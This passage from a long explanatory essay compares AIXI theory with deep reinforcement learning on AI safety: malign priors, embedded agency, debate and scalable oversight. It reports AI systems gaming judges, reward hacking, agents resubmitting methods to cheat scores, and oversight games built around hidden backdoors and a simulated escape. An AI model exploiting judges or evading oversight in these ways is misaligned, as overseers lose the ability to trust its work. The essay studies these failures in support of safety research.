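Such a contrived hypothesis could start with more weight than the true one, because the true one must locate the agent's sensors within the universe as well as describe the laws of physics. Suppose this takes 500 bits for the laws and 300 for the location. The malign hypothesis might also need 500 bits for its laws, but only 50 to locate the display, plus 100 to single out this agent from all those the beings try to influence. Its total is 650 bits instead of 800, so it starts with $2^{150}$ times the weight of the true hypothesis. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

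A pure predictor would recover. Each time the malign hypothesis gave the true outcome a probability of about one in a thousand, it would lose 10 bits of its 150-bit lead, so 15 such errors would eliminate the lead. AIXI might not recover from even the first error, if the false prediction led it into a trap.

The argument relies on AIXI's unlimited computing power, so it doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. It also assumes that the beings could work out which universal machine the agent uses and what it will observe. But a hypothesis could be malign without intelligent beings behind it, because any program would be dangerous if it predicted well until a critical moment and had too much weight in the prior.

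Wyeth wrote in 2025 that he had changed his mind about Christiano's argument. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he treats the universal prior's ability to express such surprising behaviour as a point in favour of AIXI theory.

### Is AIXI theory blind to inner alignment?

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, the problem of choosing a reward that captures what people want, from inner alignment, the problem of making the trained system pursue that reward and not some other goal. A sympathetic commenter on Wyeth's post objects that AIXI theory leaves out inner alignment because it assumes that designers can give the agent whatever goal they like.

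Wyeth replies that malign hypotheses may be AIXI's counterpart to a network with the wrong goal. AIXI has to learn how its rewards are generated, because that process is part of its environment. If a malign hypothesis has too much weight, AIXI may hold on to a deranged belief about what brings reward. It would still be trying to maximise reward, but its behaviour might look very much like goal misgeneralisation. Another commenter adds that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doesn't think it is likely to be a problem for highly advanced agents.

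AIXI might make the same mistake as the CoinRun network, but it would learn from it. Suppose AIXI had played the same training levels and gave most of its weight to a program that rewards reaching the right-hand end. On the first level with a moved coin, it might run past the coin. It would then receive no reward, discard that program and look for the coin on the next level. Cohen made much the same point on the Hear This Idea podcast, using a similar game, and he thinks agents that can't correct themselves in this way will be less capable. The CoinRun network had stopped learning, so it would have repeated its mistake on every level.

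A malign hypothesis is harder to correct because it can predict every reward correctly for years, then falsely predict an enormous reward for an irreversible action. AIXI would take the action and only afterward learn that the prediction was false. In that case, a wrong belief in AIXI could do the same damage as a wrong goal in a network.

AIXI and a deep reinforcement learning agent would still call for different precautions. AIXI's beliefs are predictions, so an operator who could see them could notice that AIXI expected a suspiciously high reward from some action. But as Wyeth points out, no general method can reliably read the programs behind those predictions. A network trained by a policy-gradient method may have no separate prediction of reward to inspect.

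The commenter's objection is therefore partly right. AIXI theory can describe an agent with false beliefs about its reward, but it doesn't explain how training gives a network its goal, and no theorem about AIXI can show that a particular network pursues reward. Wyeth himself says that anyone who wants to use a safety plan designed for AIXI in the real world must ask whether trained systems reliably try to maximise reward. Another comment on his post suggests using AIXI as a baseline for studying when RL-trained agents behave like it, which wouldn't require assuming beforehand whether they pursue reward.

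## What changes when the agent is part of the world it acts in?

AIXI's definition assumes that the environment can affect the agent only by sending it observations and rewards. Real agents run on hardware that people and other machines can damage, copy or read. Theorists have found theoretical fixes for several of the resulting problems, but mostly for agents with unlimited computing power. Deep RL avoids some of these problems in practice, although no theorem establishes when it will.

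### The line between agent and environment

No candidate program in AIXI's formula can change the rule that chooses the agent's actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. Textbook RL usually separates the agent from its environment too.

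In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy is an embedded agent: she lives in the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same material as everything else in it. Some dangers come from within her, such as a subprocess she might create while working on a problem that becomes powerful and pursues a different goal from hers.

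Being part of the world doesn't always change the problem an agent faces. Lewandowski and colleagues model an embedded agent as a small machine that a larger computation simulates. They prove that if the surroundings affect the machine only through its inputs, it is equivalent to an ordinary RL agent in a partly observable environment. Treating the agent as separate from the world can therefore cause problems only when something reaches it by another route, such as radiation, a falling object or a person reading its code.

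### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI and its computable version, AIXItl, would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI evaluates each action as if it will go on choosing the best action at every later step, and it has no hypothesis in which a falling anvil changes how it chooses.

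*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI can represent its own death in a different sense. Some programs in its prior stop producing output, so its probabilities for all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.98, the paper interprets the missing 2% as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies at that step. For an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

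Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose staying alive earns 0.7 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Death earns 0, so an agent that knows its environment tries to survive. Now suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, which normally makes no difference to an RL agent's behaviour. Staying alive then earns −0.3 per step while death still earns 0, so the same agent tries to die.

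AIXI also grows too confident that it will survive. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe environment and to one with a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 50 steps, it gives the dangerous environment only about 0.5% of the weight and puts the risk of death at the next step at about 0.05%. It would reach the same estimate even if the true risk were 10%, because an agent that is still alive has never observed its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches zero along the path the agent follows, whatever the true risk. But AIXI may still expect an untried action to be fatal.

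Yudkowsky's claim is therefore too strong. If AIXI gives enough weight to programs in which all observations stop after the anvil falls, it will leave the anvil alone, just as it avoids R in the trap example. But nothing in its definition ensures that it gives them enough weight.

*The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written mostly as a dialogue, considers whether operators could train AIXI to avoid such dangers by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. The dialogue's critic replies that AIXI would learn which actions the operators punish, and might expect no punishment when they are away. That objection applies to any agent that learns from rewards people control, but a second is specific to AIXI. A person who sees an anvil kill someone else can infer that it would kill her too. AIXI could learn that anvils destroy computers, including the one it runs on, but it has no hypothesis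 in which that computer does its thinking.

### Damage that changes the agent's choices

Some damage leaves an agent running but makes it behave differently. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

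Wyeth and Hutter designed a variant called hardened AIXI to deal with this. At every step, it recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past. If its body did something else, it attributes the difference to the environment, so it can learn that a particular room scrambles its movements. Engineers could teach it more by tampering with its hardware in harmless ways. It might then infer that an anvil would scramble its actions permanently, although it would still have no hypothesis in which its thinking is physical. The repair is plausible for an ideal agent, but it relies on people to provide this harmless experience before the agent meets a fatal danger.

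### Agents whose code others can read

In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, MIRI researcher Nate Soares describes a game that AIXItl can't win. Two robots, Rob and Omega, carry cargo worth $1 and $100 respectively. Omega will trade if it is sure that Rob will drop his cargo. It can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it checks whether the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple routine for dropping the cargo. A short handwritten program for Rob can pass this check. AIXItl never passes, however often it plays, because it controls only its output register and can't rewrite the registers that hold its own program.

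In a second game, Omega measures Rob's temperature. Each robot gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. Rob could get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes a long calculation that heats up his hardware, so a cautious Omega defects whenever Rob heats up. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs at every step, so it is always hot and gets 1 point, while an agent that could stop calculating would get 2.

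Soares grants that someone can always invent a game to punish a particular agent, but argues that a sensible agent should be able to win these two. Wyeth considers the temperature example a poor one because, he argues, an approximation of AIXI that controlled which calculations its hardware ran would learn how they affected its temperature.

Connecting AIXItl's output to its program registers might solve the first game too, but Soares warns that the rewritten agent would no longer be AIXItl and that nobody could be sure it would still have a model of its environment. AIXItl's designer presented it as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and program length. Soares is right on the narrower point that this is false once the program is part of the world.

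These games are less contrived for software agents than for people, who rarely negotiate with someone who can read their neurons. A developer usually has a complete copy of an agent and can run it in advance to see what it will do.

### Self-modification

Real agents might rewrite their code, acquire more hardware or build a successor. Soares objects more broadly that AIXI theory has no tools for studying whether an agent's goals would survive such changes. AIXI doesn't need to make itself more intelligent, because its definition already gives it unlimited computing power.

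Wyeth largely accepts this criticism. He tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning engine, as a model of an agent managing its own thinking, but decided that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study. An agent with that much power has no use for a calculator or notepad. He no longer believes AIXI theory can directly address problems of limited computation, though he thinks studying approximations may help.

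### Why two AIXIs can't model each other

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable. If two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. The proof that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions doesn't apply here, because it requires the true environment to be among those hypotheses. AIQI's guarantee also requires this condition, which is called a grain of truth.

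Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't obviously help. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each could calculate the other's choice exactly, the first would copy the second and the second would do the opposite of the first, but no pair of choices satisfies both conditions.

A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering some questions at random. A program can query the oracle on whether a particular program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher than that number and no if it is lower. If the probability equals the number, the oracle may answer at random.

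A program could ask an oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the rules allow either answer.

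MIRI researchers used such an oracle to define a version of AIXI that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. In his thesis, Leike shows that a suitable class is limit computable. He also proves that agents using Thompson sampling over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment they share. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

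This solves the grain-of-truth problem for ideal agents. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness but consider its need for unlimited computing power a serious limitation. Two real agents may fail to predict each other because neither has enough time to do the computation.

### Predicting actions as well as observations

A simpler repair is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

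Wyeth and Hutter study an environment in which the reward equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. If AIXI's ordinary prior gives this environment a weight of 0.001, AIXI gives the correct sequence of rewards a probability of at least 0.001, however long the sequence is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI, some sequences of actions make this probability fall to zero. Joint AIXI's hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict actions as well as rewards, so a hypothesis that predicts the rewards correctly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

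The proof uses worst-case actions, which can't follow any computable pattern. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, so it could still behave well in practice.

A small change to the predictor also helps. The universal distribution assigns some probability to the history ending, and Wyeth and Hutter rescale its predictions so they add up to 1. They prove that the rescaled version eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this probably doesn't extend to noisy environments, but the question is open.

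The informal criticism therefore holds in a weaker form. The obvious repair loses one of AIXI's guarantees, but nobody has shown that the repaired agent would behave badly.

### Cooperation between copies

An agent that predicts its own actions can also learn from them. This exposes it to the causal delusions that AIXI avoids, but it also lets the agent draw more reasonable inferences when it deals with a copy of itself.

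In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, developed this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. A reflective oracle lets the hypotheses include the true universe.

Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An ordinary agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own. If it expects the other to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so it always defects. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice with some probability *s*. Cooperating is then worth 3*s* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*s*, so the agent cooperates if *s* is more than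 about 71%.

The Solomonoff prior makes such similarities more likely. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. Agents can also be similar without being exact copies, for example when developers build them from the same base model.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. The outcome depends on what each agent believes about how its choices relate to those of others, so cooperation isn't guaranteed. Supporters of causal decision theory would still defect against a copy, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Developers may not always want copies to cooperate. If one copy of a model checks another's work, the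 reasoning that leads copies to cooperate could also lead it to overlook mistakes.

### Does deep RL do better?

A trained network has no explicit boundary between itself and the world. A language model learns from text about computers that overheat, crash and run copies of programs, and it reads its own earlier outputs in the same form as the rest of its context. Meulemans and colleagues suggest their embedded agents as a theoretical model of today's agents because both predict actions and observations together.

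An agent can also learn about its own destruction from repeated attempts in training, whereas AIXI has only one lifetime. If a coding agent shuts down the machine it is running on, it fails the task and gets no reward. The next update makes that action less likely, and training continues with other attempts. But this works only for dangers that occur in training.

However, the training algorithm does separate the agent from its environment. Suppose a network plays the prisoner's dilemma above against a copy of itself, and both cooperate half the time. If both cooperated 51% of the time, the average reward would rise by about 0.02 per game. But an ordinary policy-gradient update treats the copy as a fixed part of the environment. Cooperating 1 percentage point more often would then lower the network's average reward by 0.015 per game, so the update makes it cooperate less. If this continues,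 both copies end up defecting and each get 1 per game instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

The same limitation would matter if Omega read a network's parameters before deciding whether to trade. A policy-gradient update credits only the actions the network takes, so it would not account for any direct effect of the parameters on the reward. Deep RL therefore makes some of the same mistakes as AIXI, even though the network may have learned that it runs on a computer.

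No theorem establishes what a trained network will learn about itself. A language model may describe its hardware accurately and still act as if damage to that hardware didn't matter, so an accurate description is little evidence of how the model would act.

### Small repairs or a different theory

Wyeth suspects that a small change to AIXI could solve, or at least patch, its problems with embeddedness. He points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies. They had evolved to feel pain, so they learned to avoid injury without any theory of the brain. He adds that the standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect it to produce very capable agents.

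His own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and observations together. Like Self-AIXI, it predicts its later actions instead of planning them, so it can allow for radiation that might change its later choices. But predicting its own actions creates a problem of self-trust. Suppose the agent can stay on an island, worth 0.5, or jump into the water. Once in the water, it can choose to swim to a better island, worth 1, or to sink, worth 0. It is an excellent swimmer, but it jumps only if it predicts at least a 50% chance that it will choose to swim. If it starts with less confidence than that, it may never jump, and so never learn whether it would choose to swim.

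AIXI would jump immediately, because it plans its later actions and assumes it will carry them out. Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI becomes nearly optimal if it starts with enough trust in itself, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

*The Problem with AIXI* argues for replacing Solomonoff induction rather than patching it, because patches may give the agent false beliefs that cause new errors. In the dialogue, AIXI's defender suggests putting AIXI through a simulated hell before its life begins, so that it believes it would go back there if its body were destroyed, and fears this. The critic replies that this belief could distort AIXI's other predictions, or AIXI might eventually work out that it was false.

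The most radical alternative is Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, where the agent is only a collection of bits inside the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Much of the disagreement is about computing limits. Wyeth thinks critics at MIRI set a very high standard, because a complete theory of embedded agents with limited computing power would almost amount to a design for superintelligence. Studying an easier problem first is reasonable, and the work on hardened AIXI and reflective oracles shows that some faults have little to do with computing limits. But a theory that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out the self-modification Soares wants to study, in which an agent rewrites itself to think faster because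 its computing power is limited.

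## How do the limits of human oversight bear on the choice?

Where no program can check an agent's work, a person or another AI system has to judge it, and judges make mistakes. AIXI needs such a judge as much as deep RL does and would exploit the judge's mistakes more thoroughly, so these mistakes are not a reason to prefer AIXI.

### Work that no program can score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy otherwise. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. The hard cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether,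 despite a lack of evidence for it.

Physicists corrected that mistake through experiment. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on the safety of very capable AI can't rely on the same process. A developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

RL on a fuzzy task trains an agent to win the judge's approval. If a research agent gets a reward whenever a reviewer accepts its report, training removes the kinds of error the reviewer catches and leaves the kinds the reviewer misses, so acceptance becomes weaker evidence of good work. An agent's errors may also differ from a person's. For instance, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

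### How search finds a judge's rare errors

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is wrong but would convince the judge. The chance that *n* samples include at least one such answer is $1-0.999^n$, which is 63% for 1,000 samples and 99.3% for 5,000.

The damage depends on how often the model gives a right answer. If one answer in ten is right, the judge accepts about 100 right answers for every wrong one, and 1% of the rewards go to mistakes. If the task is harder and one answer in 10,000 is right, the same judge accepts ten wrong answers for every right one, and 91% of the rewards go to mistakes. In both cases, a developer who tested the judge on a random sample of answers would find it wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

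RL then makes the problem worse. Each rewarded mistake makes similar answers more likely, so they soon make up more than one in 1,000.

### Three ways to extend a judge

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. Jan Leike and colleagues put forward an early proposal, recursive reward modelling, in 2018. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a chain in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively more capable reward models help train more powerful systems. Three of the proposal's six authors, Leike, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, had earlier worked on the theory of AIXI.

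In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei also proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program while a second system looks for faults in it. The second system claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the company uses. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

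In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, researchers fine-tune a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. It might do so if it already learned the right concept in pretraining and the labels only need to indicate which concept to use. It might also learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes.

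### A wider gap makes oversight harder

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the gap in capability affects the overseer's chances of success. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one, the Houdini hid a backdoor in a program and the Guard looked for it. The others were a debate with the Guard as judge, the party game Mafia, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

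They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten games for every one lost. They then fitted lines relating each model's rating in a game to its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

From these lines they estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, with the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The estimates were lower for wider gaps. Debate has the highest figure, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

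Extra steps don't always help. Suppose each point of general rating adds one point of skill in the game, for both sides. If the game favours neither side, a Guard has a 9.1% chance against a Houdini 400 points stronger. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 24% chance at each, but only a 5.8% chance of passing both. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points, using two steps instead of one raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%.

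The estimates shouldn't be taken as forecasts for current systems, because Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive, used fairly simple games and never ran a complete chain of overseers. Their backdoor results are somewhat encouraging. Stronger models won more often because their backdoors were more likely to work, not because Guards found working backdoors harder to spot.

### What a debate protocol can prove

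In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can win by splitting a false claim into smaller claims so that its opponent can't find a false one among them. For example, the debater might say that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so the honest opponent knows only that at least one of the ten claims is false. To tell which, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

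The original theory of debate missed this problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so an analysis of debates between AIXIs would miss the problem too.

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
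3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains only if she gets the direction right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

In the factoring example, Bob could assign a probability of about 90% to each claim that a range contains no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably profit from his errors.

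Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all her subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her expected payoff to roughly what her correct answers earn, even if her argument is unstable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. The conclusion is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to hold has a ρ of 10, because even if each has only a 10% chance of being false, it can be certain that at least one is false. If every way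 of dividing a true claim into subclaims has too high a ρ, Alice may lose even when she is honest.

Bob's computation also limits the method, because it grows roughly in proportion to $8^q$, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.

The theorem assumes the person's verdict on the last small claim is correct, so it can extend human judgement but not correct it. It also doesn't show that RL will find the winning strategies. The July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error that the definition of stability caused in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

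### Debate experiments in 2026

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested debate as a way of training a model (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They used maths problems with known answers but hid the answers from the judge, so that they could identify when the judge accepted a wrong answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution. The solver and critic were each scored by their share of the judge's eight votes, so if six votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

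Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.8% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap, although the gain was only about two percentage points. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

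The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. A limit of 150 words prevented this, but it also restricts what an honest critic can explain. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five experiments to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy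 did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The human result is encouraging, but a judge who is wrong 42% of the time still leaves RL many errors to exploit if they follow a pattern. With weighted voting, adding human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. Carro and colleagues also found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, so adding copies of the same judge may provide little protection.

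### Letting AI systems do the alignment research

AI systems might also make up for scarce human attention by doing alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study with Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single weak test.

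For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults people had worked on. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

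Some agents tried to exploit that noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts from the results.

They also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

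People already knew how to measure every fault in the study. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a further step, combining many findings into a judgement that a system is safe. Suppose ten papers support that judgement and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million if their errors are independent, but it could be 20% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. AI systems doing research are especially likely to make the same mistakes when they share weights and training data, and existing oversight methods don't handle such correlations well.

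### Would AIXI need a less reliable judge?

Nothing in AIXI's formula determines whether a legal opinion is sound, so someone has to build the judge before AIXI can start work.

AIXI would also be more likely than a deep RL agent to exploit that judge's errors. More accurate predictions make a planner less prone to errors of its own, but they also help it find the judge's. Suppose a judge would give the best honest report a score of 0.9, but would give a certain false report a score of 1. A deep RL agent learns to write the false report only if that report, or a similar one, turns up in training. AIXI can predict how the judge would score reports it has never written, so once it has learned enough about the judge, it would submit the false report every time.

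Deep RL agents are safer in this respect only because they search less well, and that advantage will shrink as they improve. Even with a perfect judge, AIXI would still have a reason to tamper with its reward.

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth sees a benefit in AIXI pursuing only its reward, because this makes it hard for researchers to persuade themselves that it is friendly. That is a reason to use AIXI to study what a flawed judge might lead to, but not a reason to give AIXI such a judge.

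### AIXI with other goals

Wyeth and Hutter generalised AIXI in December 2025 so that it need not maximise rewards. The designer chooses a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history, and the agent maximises its expected value. They did this partly because an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it, so a goal that users could specify might be safer.

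They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose pressing a button for the first time at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing it at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

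The designer also has to decide how to interpret a program that stops producing output. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it instead as ignorance about what comes next, and planning for the worst case.

Whether the end of output is interpreted as death or ignorance can reverse the agent's decision. In one example, a safe action earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the output before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of ½, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 under the death interpretation, which counts missing rewards as 0, but 4/3 under the ignorance interpretation, which counts them as 1, the lowest reward in this environment. The mathematics doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

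A general utility function gives the designer more to judge because it must score every history the agent might bring about. To make AIXI write sound legal advice, someone would have to define a function that scores sound advice above unsound advice in all of those histories. The function can use only the agent's actions and observations, so a convincing false observation could score as well as a true one. A developer could train a network on human ratings to compute the function, but the network would learn the raters' mistakes.

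### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the agent treats a person's words and actions as evidence of what that person wants. This gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to design A being best for its user and 40% to design B. The right design has a payoff of 1, the wrong one has a payoff of 0, and asking the user lowers the payoff by 0.1. If the user always knows which design is right, asking has an expected payoff of 0.9, while choosing A without asking has an expected payoff of 0.6, so the agent asks.

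If the user is right only 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the agent gains nothing by it. If the agent wrongly assumes that the user is always right, it will ask, follow the answer and choose the wrong design 30% of the time. An assistance game therefore needs an accurate account of how people's answers relate to their interests, including their mistakes about work they don't understand, and oversight is difficult because nobody has such an account.

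Wyeth raises the more basic problem that research on assistance games usually takes for granted which part of the world is the person. A real agent might receive its instructions through a computer terminal, and it is unclear what it would mean to serve the interests of a terminal. Someone else could take over the keyboard, or the agent could influence what the user types.

A trained network or an agent like AIXI could play the assistant, so assistance games don't favour either approach.

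### More theory, or easier tasks?

People who accept all this can still disagree about what to do. Some conclude that a theory of generalisation has become more urgent. Developers might train an agent on work they can check and hope that its skill carries over to work they can't. For example, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design better ones. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't measure whether the skill has carried over if they can't judge the new tests. They would need either a better judge or a theory that predicts how the agent generalises.

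Wyeth is sceptical of trying to give an agent the right values directly. Theorems about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, and he thinks the remaining errors could easily spoil a precise description of human values. He has more confidence in an agent that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals. Theorists have designed agents of roughly this kind, some of which defer to a human mentor.

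This is a good argument for studying generalisation and correction, but it doesn't favour AIXI in particular. A theory of generalisation would have to cover trained networks to be useful to developers.

Others expect deep RL to remain manageable if developers choose tasks they can supervise. Developers can keep training episodes short enough for a person to review, use automatic tests where these exist, and give the judge a critic. Experiments by Kenton and colleagues and Chen and colleagues support this approach for maths problems and known faults. This approach is also available now, whereas nobody has the theory the first group wants.

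Its weakness is that the most valuable tasks may not stay within these limits. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when agents work for days at a time. Testing each remedy would then be slow, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A developer would have to give up some profitable uses of agents or accept that people can't check all of the work.

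Experiments could show how far assisted judges can be trusted. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, and research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff. If non-experts with AI help came close to the experts' verdicts, and still did as the AI systems became more capable, the case for relying on supervised deep RL would be much stronger.

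## Can safety proofs about ideal agents be carried over to trained ones?

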